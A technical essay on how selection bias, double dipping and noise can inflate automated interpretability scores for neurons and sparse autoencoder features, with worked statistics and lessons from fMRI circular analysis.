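# Selection bias and double dipping in automated interpretability evaluations

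## How a feature gets an interpretability score, and where choices enter

Automated interpretability methods describe the inner units of a neural network without a person having to study each one. A language model, the explainer, receives texts that make a unit respond and writes a short description of what they have in common. A scorer, often the same model, uses the description to predict how the unit responds to further texts, and the unit's score measures how good these predictions are. Researchers publish the scores of striking units, count how many units pass some threshold, or rank competing methods by their average scores. Any of these figures can be too high when researchers try many variants on overlapping data and report the ones that did well. Judging how much too high requires knowing how the score is produced and who makes each choice.

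### Activations, neurons and sparse autoencoders

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which each layer revises. A neuron is a single unit of the network, with one activation per token. The explainer-and-scorer method began with neurons, when Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 explain the neurons of the older model GPT-2. OpenAI wrote in its summary of the work that the vast majority of the 307,200 explanations, one per neuron, scored poorly. One reason is that most neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of text, as Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*.

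A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find better units. It is a small network that turns a list of activations x into a longer list h, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds x from h. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for comparing SAEs, write the basic version as

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D,$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to make the following quantity small:

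$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1 .$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt list. The second adds up the entries of h and so pushes most of them to zero. The researcher chooses λ, which sets the balance between an accurate copy and a sparse h.

Each entry of h is a unit of the autoencoder and is called a feature, whether or not it stands for a real concept. The full set of features from one training run is a dictionary. One of the dictionaries that Paulo and colleagues studied has about 131,000 features, which is too many to read through by hand. Fewer than 60 of them are active on any one token.

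### From texts to a sentence

Nobody yet knows what activates feature 812, a hypothetical feature in some dictionary. It activates strongly on words for delay in sentences about trains and flights, and weakly on similar words in sentences about meetings and court hearings.

The researcher first runs the language model and the dictionary over a large body of text, the corpus, and records every place where feature 812 is above zero. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of web text. Even with that much text, on average 30% of the features in a layer activated no more than 200 times in the 131,000-feature dictionary, and 15% never activated.

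Next, the explainer receives some of the passages. In the same pipeline, it gets 40, each 32 tokens long, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed underneath. The explanation can depend on how the researcher selects these passages. If the researcher picks the ones with the highest activations, nearly all of them are about trains and flights, and the explainer might write "Delays to trains and flights". If the researcher picks passages from the whole range of activations, it might write "Words for lateness or postponement".

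Real features behave like this too. Paulo and colleagues tested a feature that responds to the word "buffer" and related words. The top passages gave a narrow explanation that scored 0.74 on the detection task described below, and sampling from the whole range gave a broader one that scored 0.93. For another feature, concerned with food and leftovers, the order reversed. The explanation from the top passages scored 0.89, while the one from the whole range missed the pattern, vaguely described prepositions, and scored 0.54. Sampling from the whole range did better on average, but a researcher who tries both methods on every feature and keeps the higher score will get a higher average than either method gives alone.

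### From a sentence to a score

In simulation, the original scoring task, the scorer reads the explanation and predicts the strength of the feature's activation on every token of some test passages. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions s and the true activations a:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(s_t - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}} .$$

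A value of 1 means a perfect positive linear relation between predictions and activations, and 0 means none. The researcher pools the tokens from all the test passages and computes a single correlation across them.

The score depends a good deal on which passages are in that set. A protocol in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes the 20 passages with the highest activations, gives five to the explainer, and scores the explanation on another five high-activating passages mixed with five random ones. This "top-and-random" mixture is common. When Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, scored on random passages alone, the scores were significantly lower. They argue that a small random sample understates the true correlation because it mostly misses the rare large activations. They may well be right,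 but both methods are defensible, and they can give the same explanation different scores.

Detection is an easier task, in which the scorer reads the explanation and predicts whether the feature activates anywhere in each passage. Here are ten invented items for feature 812, with the explanation "Delays to trains and flights".

| Passage | Feature activates | Scorer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| the 8:15 to Leeds is delayed again | yes | yes |
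| our flight left three hours late | yes | yes |
| snow has held up every train north | yes | yes |
| expect delays of an hour at the airport | yes | yes |
| we missed the connection because of the late arrival | yes | yes |
| the judge postponed the hearing until March | yes | no |
| she moved the meeting back a week | yes | no |
| the express pulled in on time | no | yes |
| add the onions and stir | no | no |
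| a treaty from 1848 | no | no |

The scorer recognises five of the seven activating passages and correctly rejects two of the three others. Balanced accuracy is the average of these two success rates:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{activating items answered "yes"}}{\text{all activating items}} + \frac{\text{other items answered "no"}}{\text{all other items}}\right) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{5}{7} + \frac{2}{3}\right) \approx 0.69 .$$

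Plain accuracy on these items is 0.70, which looks similar. But a scorer that answered "yes" to every item would also get 0.70, and its balanced accuracy would be 0.50, the value for guessing. The research group EleutherAI, whose detection and fuzzing tests used 50 activating passages and 20 others, therefore reports balanced accuracy.

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility* (2025) describes SAEBench's interpretability score as plain accuracy, the share of passages that the judge labels correctly. Other teams use the AUC, the probability that the scorer ranks a random activating item above a random non-activating one. If the scorer answers only yes or no, and ties count as half, the AUC equals the balanced accuracy.

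The third task, fuzzing, works on single tokens. The scorer receives passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. For feature 812, a correctly marked item would have "delayed" marked in the first passage of the table, and an incorrectly marked one might have "Leeds" marked. EleutherAI built 70 such items per feature, 50 with correct markings and 20 with randomly chosen non-activating tokens marked.

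Scores from different tasks do not always agree closely. Over 800 explanations, Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation, but only 0.44 between detection and simulation. One feature scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. Its explanation ("Verbs that link a subject to additional information...") was good enough to confirm a marked "is", but not to tell which sentences would activate the feature.

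### Selection bias and double dipping

In the ten-item example, the random draw of passages could have supplied another cooking sentence instead of the one about the punctual express. The scorer would then probably have rejected all three non-activating passages, and the same feature and explanation would have scored 0.86 instead of 0.69. Scoring sets in practice are larger, so a single item changes the score less.

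It helps to write the score of feature i as

$$S_i = q_i + e_i ,$$

where q is the average score that the same procedure would give the feature over endless fresh draws of passages, and e is the luck of the draw that the researcher happened to use. For a feature that someone named in advance, e averages zero. This is ordinary noise. It makes the score less certain but does not push it up or down.

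Suppose a researcher scores a thousand features and displays the one with the highest S. Features reach the top partly because q is high and partly because e is high, so features picked this way have an average e above zero. Selection bias is error that arises when the choice of which cases to report is related to the result. The winner's curse is the form of selection bias in which the best of several noisy estimates tends to exceed its true value.

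Double dipping, or circular analysis, means using the same data to choose what to test and to test it. Suppose the explainer writes five candidate sentences for feature 812, and the researcher scores all five on the ten passages in the table and reports the highest score. That score will be too high on average, even if the winning sentence really is the best of the five, because it includes the luck that helped the sentence win. Scoring the winning sentence on ten fresh passages would remove this upward bias, because its luck on the first ten doesn't carry over.

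Selection bias can occur without double dipping. A researcher who drops all rare features before scoring has not used any scores to select features, but the interpretability rate of the remaining features will still be misleading if rare features are harder (or easier) to explain than common ones.

Testing on fresh passages does not fix a metric that measures the wrong thing. With such a metric, q itself is high for reasons that have little to do with what the researcher cares about. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on networks with random weights and in many settings got scores similar to those from trained networks. Repeating those measurements on new text would give the same high scores. A score that holds up on fresh text is therefore free of one kind of error, but the test cannot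 establish that the feature reflects anything the network learned.

### Where someone chooses

Researchers make at least ten decisions between training an SAE and reporting an interpretability score in an abstract. The table lists them in rough order and shows whether the data behind the final score can influence each one.

| Choice | Can someone make it on the scoring data? |
|---|---|
| Training seed (the random starting point) | Yes, by training several dictionaries and keeping the one that scores best |
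| Dictionary size and sparsity | Yes, in the same way |
| Layer of the network | Yes, by scoring several layers and featuring the best |
| Corpus | Yes, by comparing scores across corpora |
| Features sampled | Yes, by dropping features after scoring; filters on activation counts use the same texts but not the scores |
| Examples drawn | Yes, by drawing again after a poor result |
| Explanation kept | Yes, and ranking candidates by score does this by design |
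| Scorer, including its prompt and task | Yes, by trying several on the features in the final report |
| Threshold for "interpretable" | Yes, by setting it after looking at the scores |
| Run reported | Yes, and usually so, because this decision comes after the scores exist |

These choices are harmless by themselves, and some, such as picking a layer, are unavoidable. They become a problem when researchers base them on the scores and then report those same scores as a measurement.

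Training choices quickly multiply into many possible dictionaries. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs, covering seven designs, three dictionary sizes and a wide range of sparsities, and published them all. If a team trained such a grid privately and described only one dictionary, readers could not know about the others. Automation makes large searches easier. The forum post *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes running an AI agent in a loop, where each round produced an idea, an implementation, an experiment and a written report. One training run took about 20 minutes, and the agent raised the F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) on a synthetic benchmark from 0.88 to 0.97. That benchmark used no explainer or scorer, but the same loop could be used to optimize an interpretability score.

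Which features can get a score depends on the corpus. In experiments on the small language model Pythia-160M, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) found at least one activating passage for 258 sampled features in the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, but for only 215 in Wikipedia. On a larger model, a strict requirement of ten activating passages would have cut the number of features by 51%. The researchers call this a small selection bias. It is small for their purpose of comparing scores for the same features under different conditions, but losing half the features matters more when estimating what share of a dictionary is interpretable.

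The same passages can also be used for both explaining and scoring. Van der Ben and colleagues give the explainer a feature's ten highest-activating sentences, and they list the top ten activating sequences as the positive items for detection. But they also call the scoring sequences held-out, so it is unclear whether the explainer and the scorer shared passages. If they did, the explainer had already seen the positive items, which are half of the test, when it wrote its explanation.

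The choice of explanation is the clearest case of a choice made on scoring data. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) described every neuron in the main processing blocks of a Llama model by generating 25 candidate sentences and keeping the one with the highest simulation score. Candidates' scores vary widely. Five printed for one neuron scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86, and the best one identified the pattern, which was word fragments such as "ab" and "LAB". Most of the gain from picking is therefore real, because when there are more candidates, the best one is better.

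When researchers keep the highest-scoring of several candidate explanations, some of its score is luck, and Choi and colleagues measured how much. They split their corpus into training, validation and test parts. They gave the explainer only training passages and ranked its candidate explanations on validation passages. Most of the scores they report come from those same validation passages, because rescoring everything would have taken 116 hours of GPU time. For 100 random neurons, they also scored the winning explanations on test passages. The validation and test scores were highly correlated and differed by 0.04 on average, with the test scores often slightly lower. Choi and colleagues conclude that the overfitting is no major problem for their results, though it may bias some absolute scores upward.

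Their design also shows that "held-out" is ambiguous. The validation passages were withheld from the explainer but used to choose among 25 candidates. Only data that played no part in any choice gives a score free of selection bias, but many reports use "held-out" for data withheld only from the explainer.

The choice of scorer can change a score by much more than 0.04. Choi and colleagues scored the same descriptions with two simulators, one they had trained for the task and a larger general model they only prompted. The average score was 0.61 with the trained simulator and 0.38 with the prompted one. Researchers can also tune prompts and settings. In their contributions statement, Bills and colleagues credit two team members with "many experiments" that led to the final prompts and scoring parameters, without saying which neurons those experiments used.

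The researcher also chooses the threshold. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. A cutoff of 0.7 or 0.9 would have given a different count from the same data. No cutoff is natural, so readers have to hope that the researcher chose it before seeing the scores.

### Three claims that selection affects differently

Of the claims people base on these scores, "this feature is interpretable" is the most vulnerable to selection bias. It depends on a single score, which is partly luck, and the features that appear in papers and demonstrations usually come from the top of a long list. If someone scored OpenAI's 1,000 best neurons again on fresh passages, their average should fall, even if nobody had made a mistake. The claim is also easy to overstate. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) interpret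 an explanation strictly, to mean that the neuron activates on all and only the texts that refer to the concept. Feature 812 fails that test under the explanation "Delays to trains and flights" because it also activates on texts about court hearings. However, the claim takes little work to check, since a researcher who wants to display five features needs fresh passages for only those five.

An estimate of the share of features that are interpretable depends less on luck in any single feature than a claim about one feature does, provided that the researcher scores a random sample of the dictionary and reports all of it. Lucky and unlucky scores partly offset each other, though not completely once there is a threshold, as the calculations in the next section show. Choices that affect every feature are a larger danger. Keeping the best of 25 explanations for each feature raises scores across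 the sample, and scoring more features doesn't remove that effect. The rate also depends on the denominator. Suppose a researcher samples 100 features, drops 20 for lack of activating passages, and finds that 56 pass. The researcher can correctly report that 70% of the scored features are interpretable, or 56% of the sample.

An error that raises two dictionaries' scores equally does not affect which one scores higher. Choi and colleagues defend their use of validation scores this way, saying that they care about comparisons more than absolute values. The defence works only if both sides had the same opportunities for selection. When they compared their automatic descriptions with those of a human expert, the machine had 25 attempts per neuron and the human about three, so validation scores would have favoured the machine. For this comparison they used the test passages instead, and the machine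 still scored higher, 0.61 to 0.55. The precaution was justified, because the 0.06 gap is not much larger than the 0.04 difference between validation and test scores.

When one dictionary design gets more chances to score well than another, the difference is usually in tuning. The inventors of a new design may train it thirty times with different settings but train the older design only once, with its default settings. Dictionary size can also bias the comparison. Karvonen and colleagues found that interpretability scores generally rise with size, so a new design with 65,000 features would tend to outscore an old one with 16,000 even if the design itself made no difference. They recommend training several SAEs of each kind across a range of sparsities, with directly comparable baselines. This addresses differences in size and sparsity but not in the number of tuning attempts, which readers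 can learn only from the developers.

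## How much selection and noise can raise a reported rate

A feature's measured score is its true score plus noise, so how much selection can raise a reported figure depends on how large the noise is. Even before anyone measures the noise, a calculation with assumed values can show how much error a given amount would cause.

### Reliability

In the equation S = q + e, suppose the true scores q in a dictionary have mean μ and standard deviation σ_q. Suppose also that the noise e has mean zero, standard deviation σ_e and no connection with q. The variances (the squared standard deviations) then add up, and reliability is the share of the total that comes from the true scores:

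$$R = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2} .$$

In a hypothetical dictionary, true scores are normally distributed with mean 0.65 and standard deviation 0.05, and the scoring procedure adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation 0.10. The variance of observed scores is 0.0025 + 0.0100 = 0.0125, so their standard deviation is 0.112. Their reliability is 0.2, which means noise accounts for four fifths of the variance. All figures below for this dictionary are calculated from these assumptions, not measured.

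The noise level is realistic for short tests. If a scorer has a 65% chance of labelling each item correctly, and the items are independent, its accuracy over n items has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{n}} ,$$

which equals 0.10 at about 23 items. *C²R* (2026), which tests a new way of training SAEs, sampled 128 features per dictionary and had the scorer judge 15 unseen passages for each. By the same formula, that design has noise of about 0.12. EleutherAI's balanced accuracy, with 50 activating passages and 20 others, would have noise of about 0.06.

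The spread of the true scores is a guess, and it affects reliability as much as the noise does. If the true scores had a standard deviation of 0.15 instead of 0.05, the same noisy test would have a reliability of 0.69 rather than 0.2. Because reliability depends on both the test and the set of features, a team can't reuse an estimate from another dictionary. Assuming a value of 0.2 isn't especially pessimistic, though. When van der Ben and colleagues redrew the passages, their estimates ranged from slightly below zero to 0.35, depending on the model and the scoring task.

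### Why high scores fall on a second draw

Someone who knows a feature's observed score S, and nothing else about the feature, can predict its true score with a straight line. The slope of the best such line is the covariance of q and S divided by the variance of S. Because the noise has no connection with q, the covariance is just the variance of q, and the slope is the reliability:

$$E[q \mid S] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\,(S - \mu) = \mu + R\,(S - \mu) .$$

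The feature's score on a second draw of passages is q plus fresh noise. That noise averages zero whatever the noise in the first draw was, so the same formula gives the expected new score. A feature that scored 0.90 in the hypothetical dictionary has an expected second score of 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.70. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

If a researcher scores 250 features and puts the top ten in a paper, those ten will have scored about 0.89 on average. On a fresh draw they should average about 0.70, and only about one of them would be in the top ten again. The ten worst features would rise from about 0.41 to about 0.60, so a researcher who discards them as uninterpretable is also acting mostly on luck. The average over all 250 features would hardly move between draws, so someone who monitored only that average would think the procedure was stable.

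The formula has done well on real data outside interpretability. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) analysed 167 online experiments that had been repeated. Using the formula to pull the original estimates towards a common mean reduced their mean absolute error by 12%.

A constant factor R is exact only if the true scores are normally distributed, so a defender of interpretability scores should challenge that assumption first. A dictionary might contain a few excellent features among many mediocre ones. Suppose ten of the 250 features have a true score of 0.90 and the other 240 have 0.64. The mean, standard deviation and reliability are almost the same as before, but the top ten on the first draw would now average about 0.93 on that draw and about 0.81 on the second, because six or seven of them would have a true score of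 0.90.

Tweedie's formula covers both cases. In the notation used here, the version in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*, a survey of methods from genetics, is

$$E[q \mid S] = S + \sigma_e^2 \, \frac{d}{dS} \ln p(S) ,$$

where p is the distribution of the observed scores and the noise is normal. Where p falls steeply, most high scores come from lucky features with lower true scores, and the correction is large. Where p has a second hump at the high end, the correction there is small. A histogram of all the scores is therefore informative about how far to trust the best ones, and a list of the top ten gives no such help.

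### Noise alone changes the share that passes

Noise also distorts the interpretability rate when nobody has selected anything. For a threshold c, the share of features that truly pass and the share that appear to pass are

$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{c - \mu}{\sigma_q}\right) \quad \text{and} \quad 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{c - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}}\right) ,$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The second denominator is larger, so noise moves the rate towards 50%. The table shows the calculation for the hypothetical dictionary.

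| Threshold | Truly pass | Appear to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 97.7% | 81.4% |
| 0.60 | 84.1% | 67.3% |
| 0.65 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.70 | 15.9% | 32.7% |
| 0.75 | 2.3% | 18.6% |
| 0.80 | 0.1% | 9.0% |

With a threshold of 0.80, about 22 of 250 features would appear to pass, even though most samples of that size would contain no feature whose true score is that high. With a threshold of 0.55, the same noise makes enough good features fail that the reported rate is too low. Noise raises the reported rate when the threshold is above the typical true score, which is where a researcher looking for exceptional features would put it.

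Scoring more features doesn't help, because with 100,000 features the researcher would only get a very precise estimate of 9.0%. Using more test items per feature helps slowly. Four times as many items would halve the noise to 0.05, and 1.7% of features would appear to pass at 0.80. With sixteen times as many (some 360 per feature), nearly 0.4% would still appear to pass, about three times the true share. The average score stays near 0.65 because the noise cancels out in a random sample. A team with a short test can therefore report an average more reliably than a rate.

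### Reporting the best of several runs

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that a decision maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect its true value to be lower than the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. The same applies to a team that trains several dictionaries, measures an interpretability rate for each, and publishes the highest.

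Suppose K dictionaries have the same true rate p, meaning the rate the procedure would give if it scored every feature. The team scores n randomly chosen features in each. Each measured rate then varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n), and the expected value of the highest rate is approximately

$$p + m_K \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} , \qquad m_K = K \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, \phi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{K-1}\, dx .$$

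Here φ is the standard normal density, and m_K is the average maximum of K standard normal draws. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) shows how to evaluate the integral for m_K numerically. The table gives the calculated gain, in percentage points, for a true rate of 50%.

| Runs tried | m_K | Gain, 200 features per run | Gain, 2,000 features per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
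| 5 | 1.16 | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.4 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8.9 | 2.8 |

A team that reports the best of 20 equally good runs, with 200 features each, will publish a rate of about 56.6% on average when the true rate is 50%. With the 128 features per dictionary in *C²R*, the same search would add about 8.3 points. Gains of this size could be mistaken for a modest improvement in method, but they are far too small to make a poor dictionary look like a good one.

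The inflation grows slowly with the number of runs. Going from 20 runs to 100 adds only 2.3 points at 200 features, so a rough count of the runs a team tried is enough to estimate the possible inflation. The number of features matters more. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) points out that on language model leaderboards, halving the winner's expected inflation takes about four times as many test tasks. The same reasoning applies to a reported rate, with scored features in place of test tasks.

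Selection inflates the best result most when the runs have equal true rates, because only luck separates them. In a 2007 correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler report that the best of three options with equal true values overstates its true value by 0.85 noise standard deviations on average. The overstatement falls to 0.54 when neighbouring options are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 when they are three apart. (The original paper printed 0.22 and 0.00 for the last two because of a simulation error.) With 200 features per run, one standard deviation is about 3.5 percentage points. If three dictionaries had true rates 3.5 points apart, the winner's reported rate would be about 1.9 points too high on average. At 10.6 points apart, it would be about 0.2 points too high.

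Xu and colleagues show the same pattern with two simulated models, each scored on 500 tasks. With true success rates of 50.0% and 50.5%, the winner's score was too high by 1.23 points on average, and the worse model won 43% of the time. When the true rates differed by 10 points, the expected inflation was less than 0.01 points.

Xu and colleagues' results for real leaderboards suggest how much the worst case overstates inflation. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, 173 models were scored on 500 tasks. If all the models were equally good and their luck were independent, the formula above would put the inflation of the top score at about 5 points. Xu and colleagues estimate 0.9 points. The models differ a great deal in ability, and they tend to fail on the same tasks, so much of their luck is shared. Winner's inflation is still not negligible in practice. Xu and colleagues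 split the tasks of 14 benchmarks in half many times, ranked the models on one half and rescored them on the other. The top model's average scores on the two halves differed by 2.4 points, averaged across the benchmarks.

Although selection inflates the winning rate, the dictionary with the highest measured rate is still the best guess at the best dictionary if all the runs have the same amount of noise. A team that only wants a dictionary to use should take it. The error comes from publishing its measured rate as an estimate of how good the dictionary is.

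### Correlated runs and shared errors

Runs often have some of their luck in common. Twenty dictionaries trained from different seeds on the same network, then scored on the same passages, will tend to do well or badly together. Luck that every run shares can't help one run beat another. To calculate the effect, split each run's noise (in units of its standard deviation) into a common part and a part of its own, a representation that *Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications* (2026) also uses:

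$$e_k = \sqrt{\rho}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\rho}\, z_k .$$

Here ρ is the correlation between any two runs, and z_0 and the z_k are independent standard normal variables. The common part is the same for every k and averages zero, so the expected maximum falls from m_K to √(1−ρ) m_K. With 20 runs and 200 features, the gain of 6.6 points falls to 4.7 at a correlation of 0.5 and to 2.1 at 0.9. Similarly, in simulations of clinical trials that compare several treatments with one control group, *Estimation in multi‐arm two‐stage trials with treatment selection and time‐to‐event endpoint* found that sharing the control group made the treatments' estimates correlated and so reduced the bias in the selected treatment's estimate.

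Correlation between runs has to be high before it much reduces the gain from reporting the best one. Suppose a researcher takes one random sample of 200 features from the hypothetical dictionary, sets the threshold at 0.65, scores the same features on 20 independent draws of passages, and reports the best draw. With a reliability of 0.2, whether a feature passes on one draw predicts little about whether it passes on the next, so the correlation between two runs' rates is only 0.13 even though they share all their features. The expected gain is 6.2 points, only slightly less than the 6.6 for entirely separate runs.

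Shared luck causes a different problem for anyone who wants the rate itself. Everything so far has treated noise as independent from feature to feature. But a corpus may happen to suit the explainer, or a scorer may be lenient, and then every feature in the run gets a higher score. Add a term c for this shared error, with standard deviation σ_c across the corpora and scorers that a researcher could reasonably have used:

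$$S_i = q_i + c + e_i , \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\bar{S}) = \sigma_c^2 + \frac{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}{n} .$$

Only the second part of the variance shrinks as n grows. Suppose σ_c is 0.03, which is small compared with the gap of 0.23 between Choi and colleagues' two simulators. The standard deviation of the run's average score is then 0.031 with 200 features and 0.030 with 2,000. Without the shared error, it would be 0.008 and 0.0025. An error bar that ignores the shared error would therefore be far too narrow, and increasingly so as the sample grows.

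A shared error of one standard deviation would raise the rate at a threshold of 0.65 from 50% to about 61%. If the researcher tries five scorer prompts whose effects have that standard deviation and keeps the one with the highest average, the expected rate is about 62%. This gain is nearly twice the gain from picking the best of 20 runs with 200 features, and it would be almost as large with 2,000 or 200,000 features. Adding features reduces the effect of luck in individual features, but not the bias from searching over corpora, prompts or scorers.

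The shared error c cancels when two dictionaries are evaluated on the same corpus with the same scorer and c shifts their scores equally, but not when someone compares a new dictionary's score with one from another team's paper.

### Keeping the best explanation

The researcher in the previous section who wrote five candidate sentences for feature 812 also took a maximum, but over explanations. Suppose the explainer writes five equally good explanations for every feature in the hypothetical dictionary, and their scores have independent noise of 0.10. Keeping the highest score for each feature raises the average by 1.16 × 0.10, or about 0.12. The share of features scoring above 0.80 rises from 9% to about a third, while the true share is still 0.1%.

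All five candidates would normally be tested on the same passages, so their chance errors are correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, the increase in the average falls to 0.08, and about a quarter of the features pass.

Real candidates differ in quality, so the shrinkage formula also applies to the candidates for one feature. If their true quality has a standard deviation of 0.10 and independent noise in their scores has the same standard deviation, the highest-scoring of five will score about 0.16 above the average candidate. Half of that is real improvement and half is luck. Choi and colleagues measured a smaller difference of 0.04 after choosing among 25 candidates, which is consistent with candidates that differ widely in quality and a fairly precise test. A team with 15 test passages per feature could see a larger difference.

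### Choosing the threshold afterwards

The simplest way to raise an interpretability rate is to lower the threshold. In the hypothetical dictionary, lowering it from 0.80 to 0.70 raises the rate from 9% to 33%. This increase doesn't depend on chance, and a reader who sees the threshold and the full distribution of scores can recalculate the rate at a different threshold.

Luck comes in when a researcher picks the threshold that makes a comparison look best. Let two dictionaries have identical distributions of scores, and score n features from each. At any threshold fixed in advance, the new dictionary's average lead is zero. If the researcher instead looks at every possible threshold and reports the one where the new dictionary leads by most, counting the equally likely orderings of the 2n scores gives an exact average for the lead (assuming no ties):

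$$\frac{1}{2n}\left(\frac{4^n}{\binom{2n}{n}} - 1\right) .$$

The increase is 6.0 percentage points for 200 features per dictionary and 2.0 points for 2,000. It would be smaller for a researcher who considers only a few round numbers.

Medical researchers have measured a similar effect. In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) treated 44,503 participants from 100 studies as a complete population and drew 1,000 simulated studies at each of several sample sizes. In each simulated study, they chose the cutoff that maximised the sum of sensitivity (the share of depressed participants who score above the cutoff) and specificity (the share of other participants who don't). The sensitivity estimates were too high by an average of 6.4 percentage points with 100 participants, 4.9 with 200, 2.2 with 500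 and 1.8 with 1,000. The specificity estimates stayed within one point of the true value. Only about 10% of participants were depressed, so a study of 200 had about 20 cases for estimating sensitivity. Interpretability researchers who tune a threshold on a small group of labelled features should expect errors of a similar size.

### When selection does no harm

A researcher can avoid all of these gains by fixing the threshold in advance, drawing features at random from the whole dictionary, scoring a single run and reporting it whatever the result. The reported rate then estimates the share of features that would appear to pass if the researcher scored the whole dictionary, and it is as likely to be too low as too high. For a rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points with 200 features and about 2 points with 2,000. To estimate the share that truly passes, the researcher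 also needs enough test items per feature to make the noise small compared with the spread of true scores. A "large sample" can therefore mean many features or many items per feature, and reports that stress the number of features often have few items for each.

Choices unrelated to noise in the interpretability scores also don't inflate the reported rate. For example, a team might pick a layer because it takes little compute to run, or a dictionary because it reconstructs activations accurately on other data. The choice may still change which features the result describes, so a rate measured on layer 8 may not hold for the whole network.

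Picking the highest of several scores biases the reported rate very little if the scores differ by much more than the noise. If someone tries three dictionaries with 2,000 features each and finds rates of 30%, 45% and 70%, the 70% needs hardly any correction, because the noise in each rate is about one point and the runner-up had almost no chance of scoring highest. If the rates were 68%, 69% and 70%, the order would be in doubt and the 70% would probably be a little too high.

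## What neuroimaging learned about circular analysis

The gains calculated above depend on assumed noise levels. In brain imaging, researchers reviewed published work, counted how often such selection had occurred, and reran some of the analyses without it.

### Picking voxels from noise

A functional MRI (fMRI) scanner records a signal related to blood oxygen every two or three seconds while a person does a task. It records this signal from tens of thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. A region of interest is a group of voxels that researchers analyse together, and they choose it by anatomy or by how the voxels respond.

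Selecting voxels by their response and then measuring that response in the same data can make noise look like an effect. Suppose researchers want to know whether some part of the brain responds more to faces than to houses. They compute this difference (a contrast) for every voxel, keep the voxels where it is large, and report their average difference. If the data for 10,000 voxels are pure noise, about 230 voxels will still show a larger response to faces by more than two standard deviations. The average difference in those 230 will be about 2.4 standard deviations, but in a second scan of the same voxels it would be about zero.

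Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, showed how easily a careful reader can miss circular analysis. They used recordings from people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. Within part of the visual system, they used all the scanning runs to select every voxel that differed between any two conditions. They then trained a classifier on the odd runs and tested it on the even ones, which they had already used to select the voxels. The classifier identified both the type of object and the judgement task with over 90% accuracy, when chance was 50%.

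Random numbers put through the same steps gave equivalent results. When the researchers chose voxels without using the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. In the real data, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75% but stayed significant. The task result was an artefact, although it had looked as good as the object result, which was real. The original analysis did split training from test data, so checking for a split would not have revealed the problem. The same is true of some interpretability scores described as held-out.

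The second demonstration by Kriegeskorte and colleagues is less dramatic but probably closer to common practice. They simulated a region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C or D. They located it by contrasting A with D, using a strict statistical test, and then compared A with B inside it. A correct test at the 5% level should find a difference in about 5 of 100 simulations, but theirs found a difference in 20 of 100. The comparison was biased because some voxels at the edge of the region were included only when noise raised their response to A. This happened even though the region was real and the method for finding it was valid.

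Kriegeskorte and colleagues read all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them (42%), and another 20 gave too little detail to tell. They did not conclude that the 57 papers were wrong, because the affected result was sometimes a side issue and nobody could measure the distortion without reanalysing the data.

### Correlations too high to be true

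Social neuroscientists had been reporting very strong correlations between brain activity and personality or emotion. In one, people's distress at social rejection correlated at 0.88 with activity in a single brain area. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, argued that such numbers were higher than the instruments allowed. Noise in either measure weakens an observed correlation, so that

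$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_A R_B} ,$$

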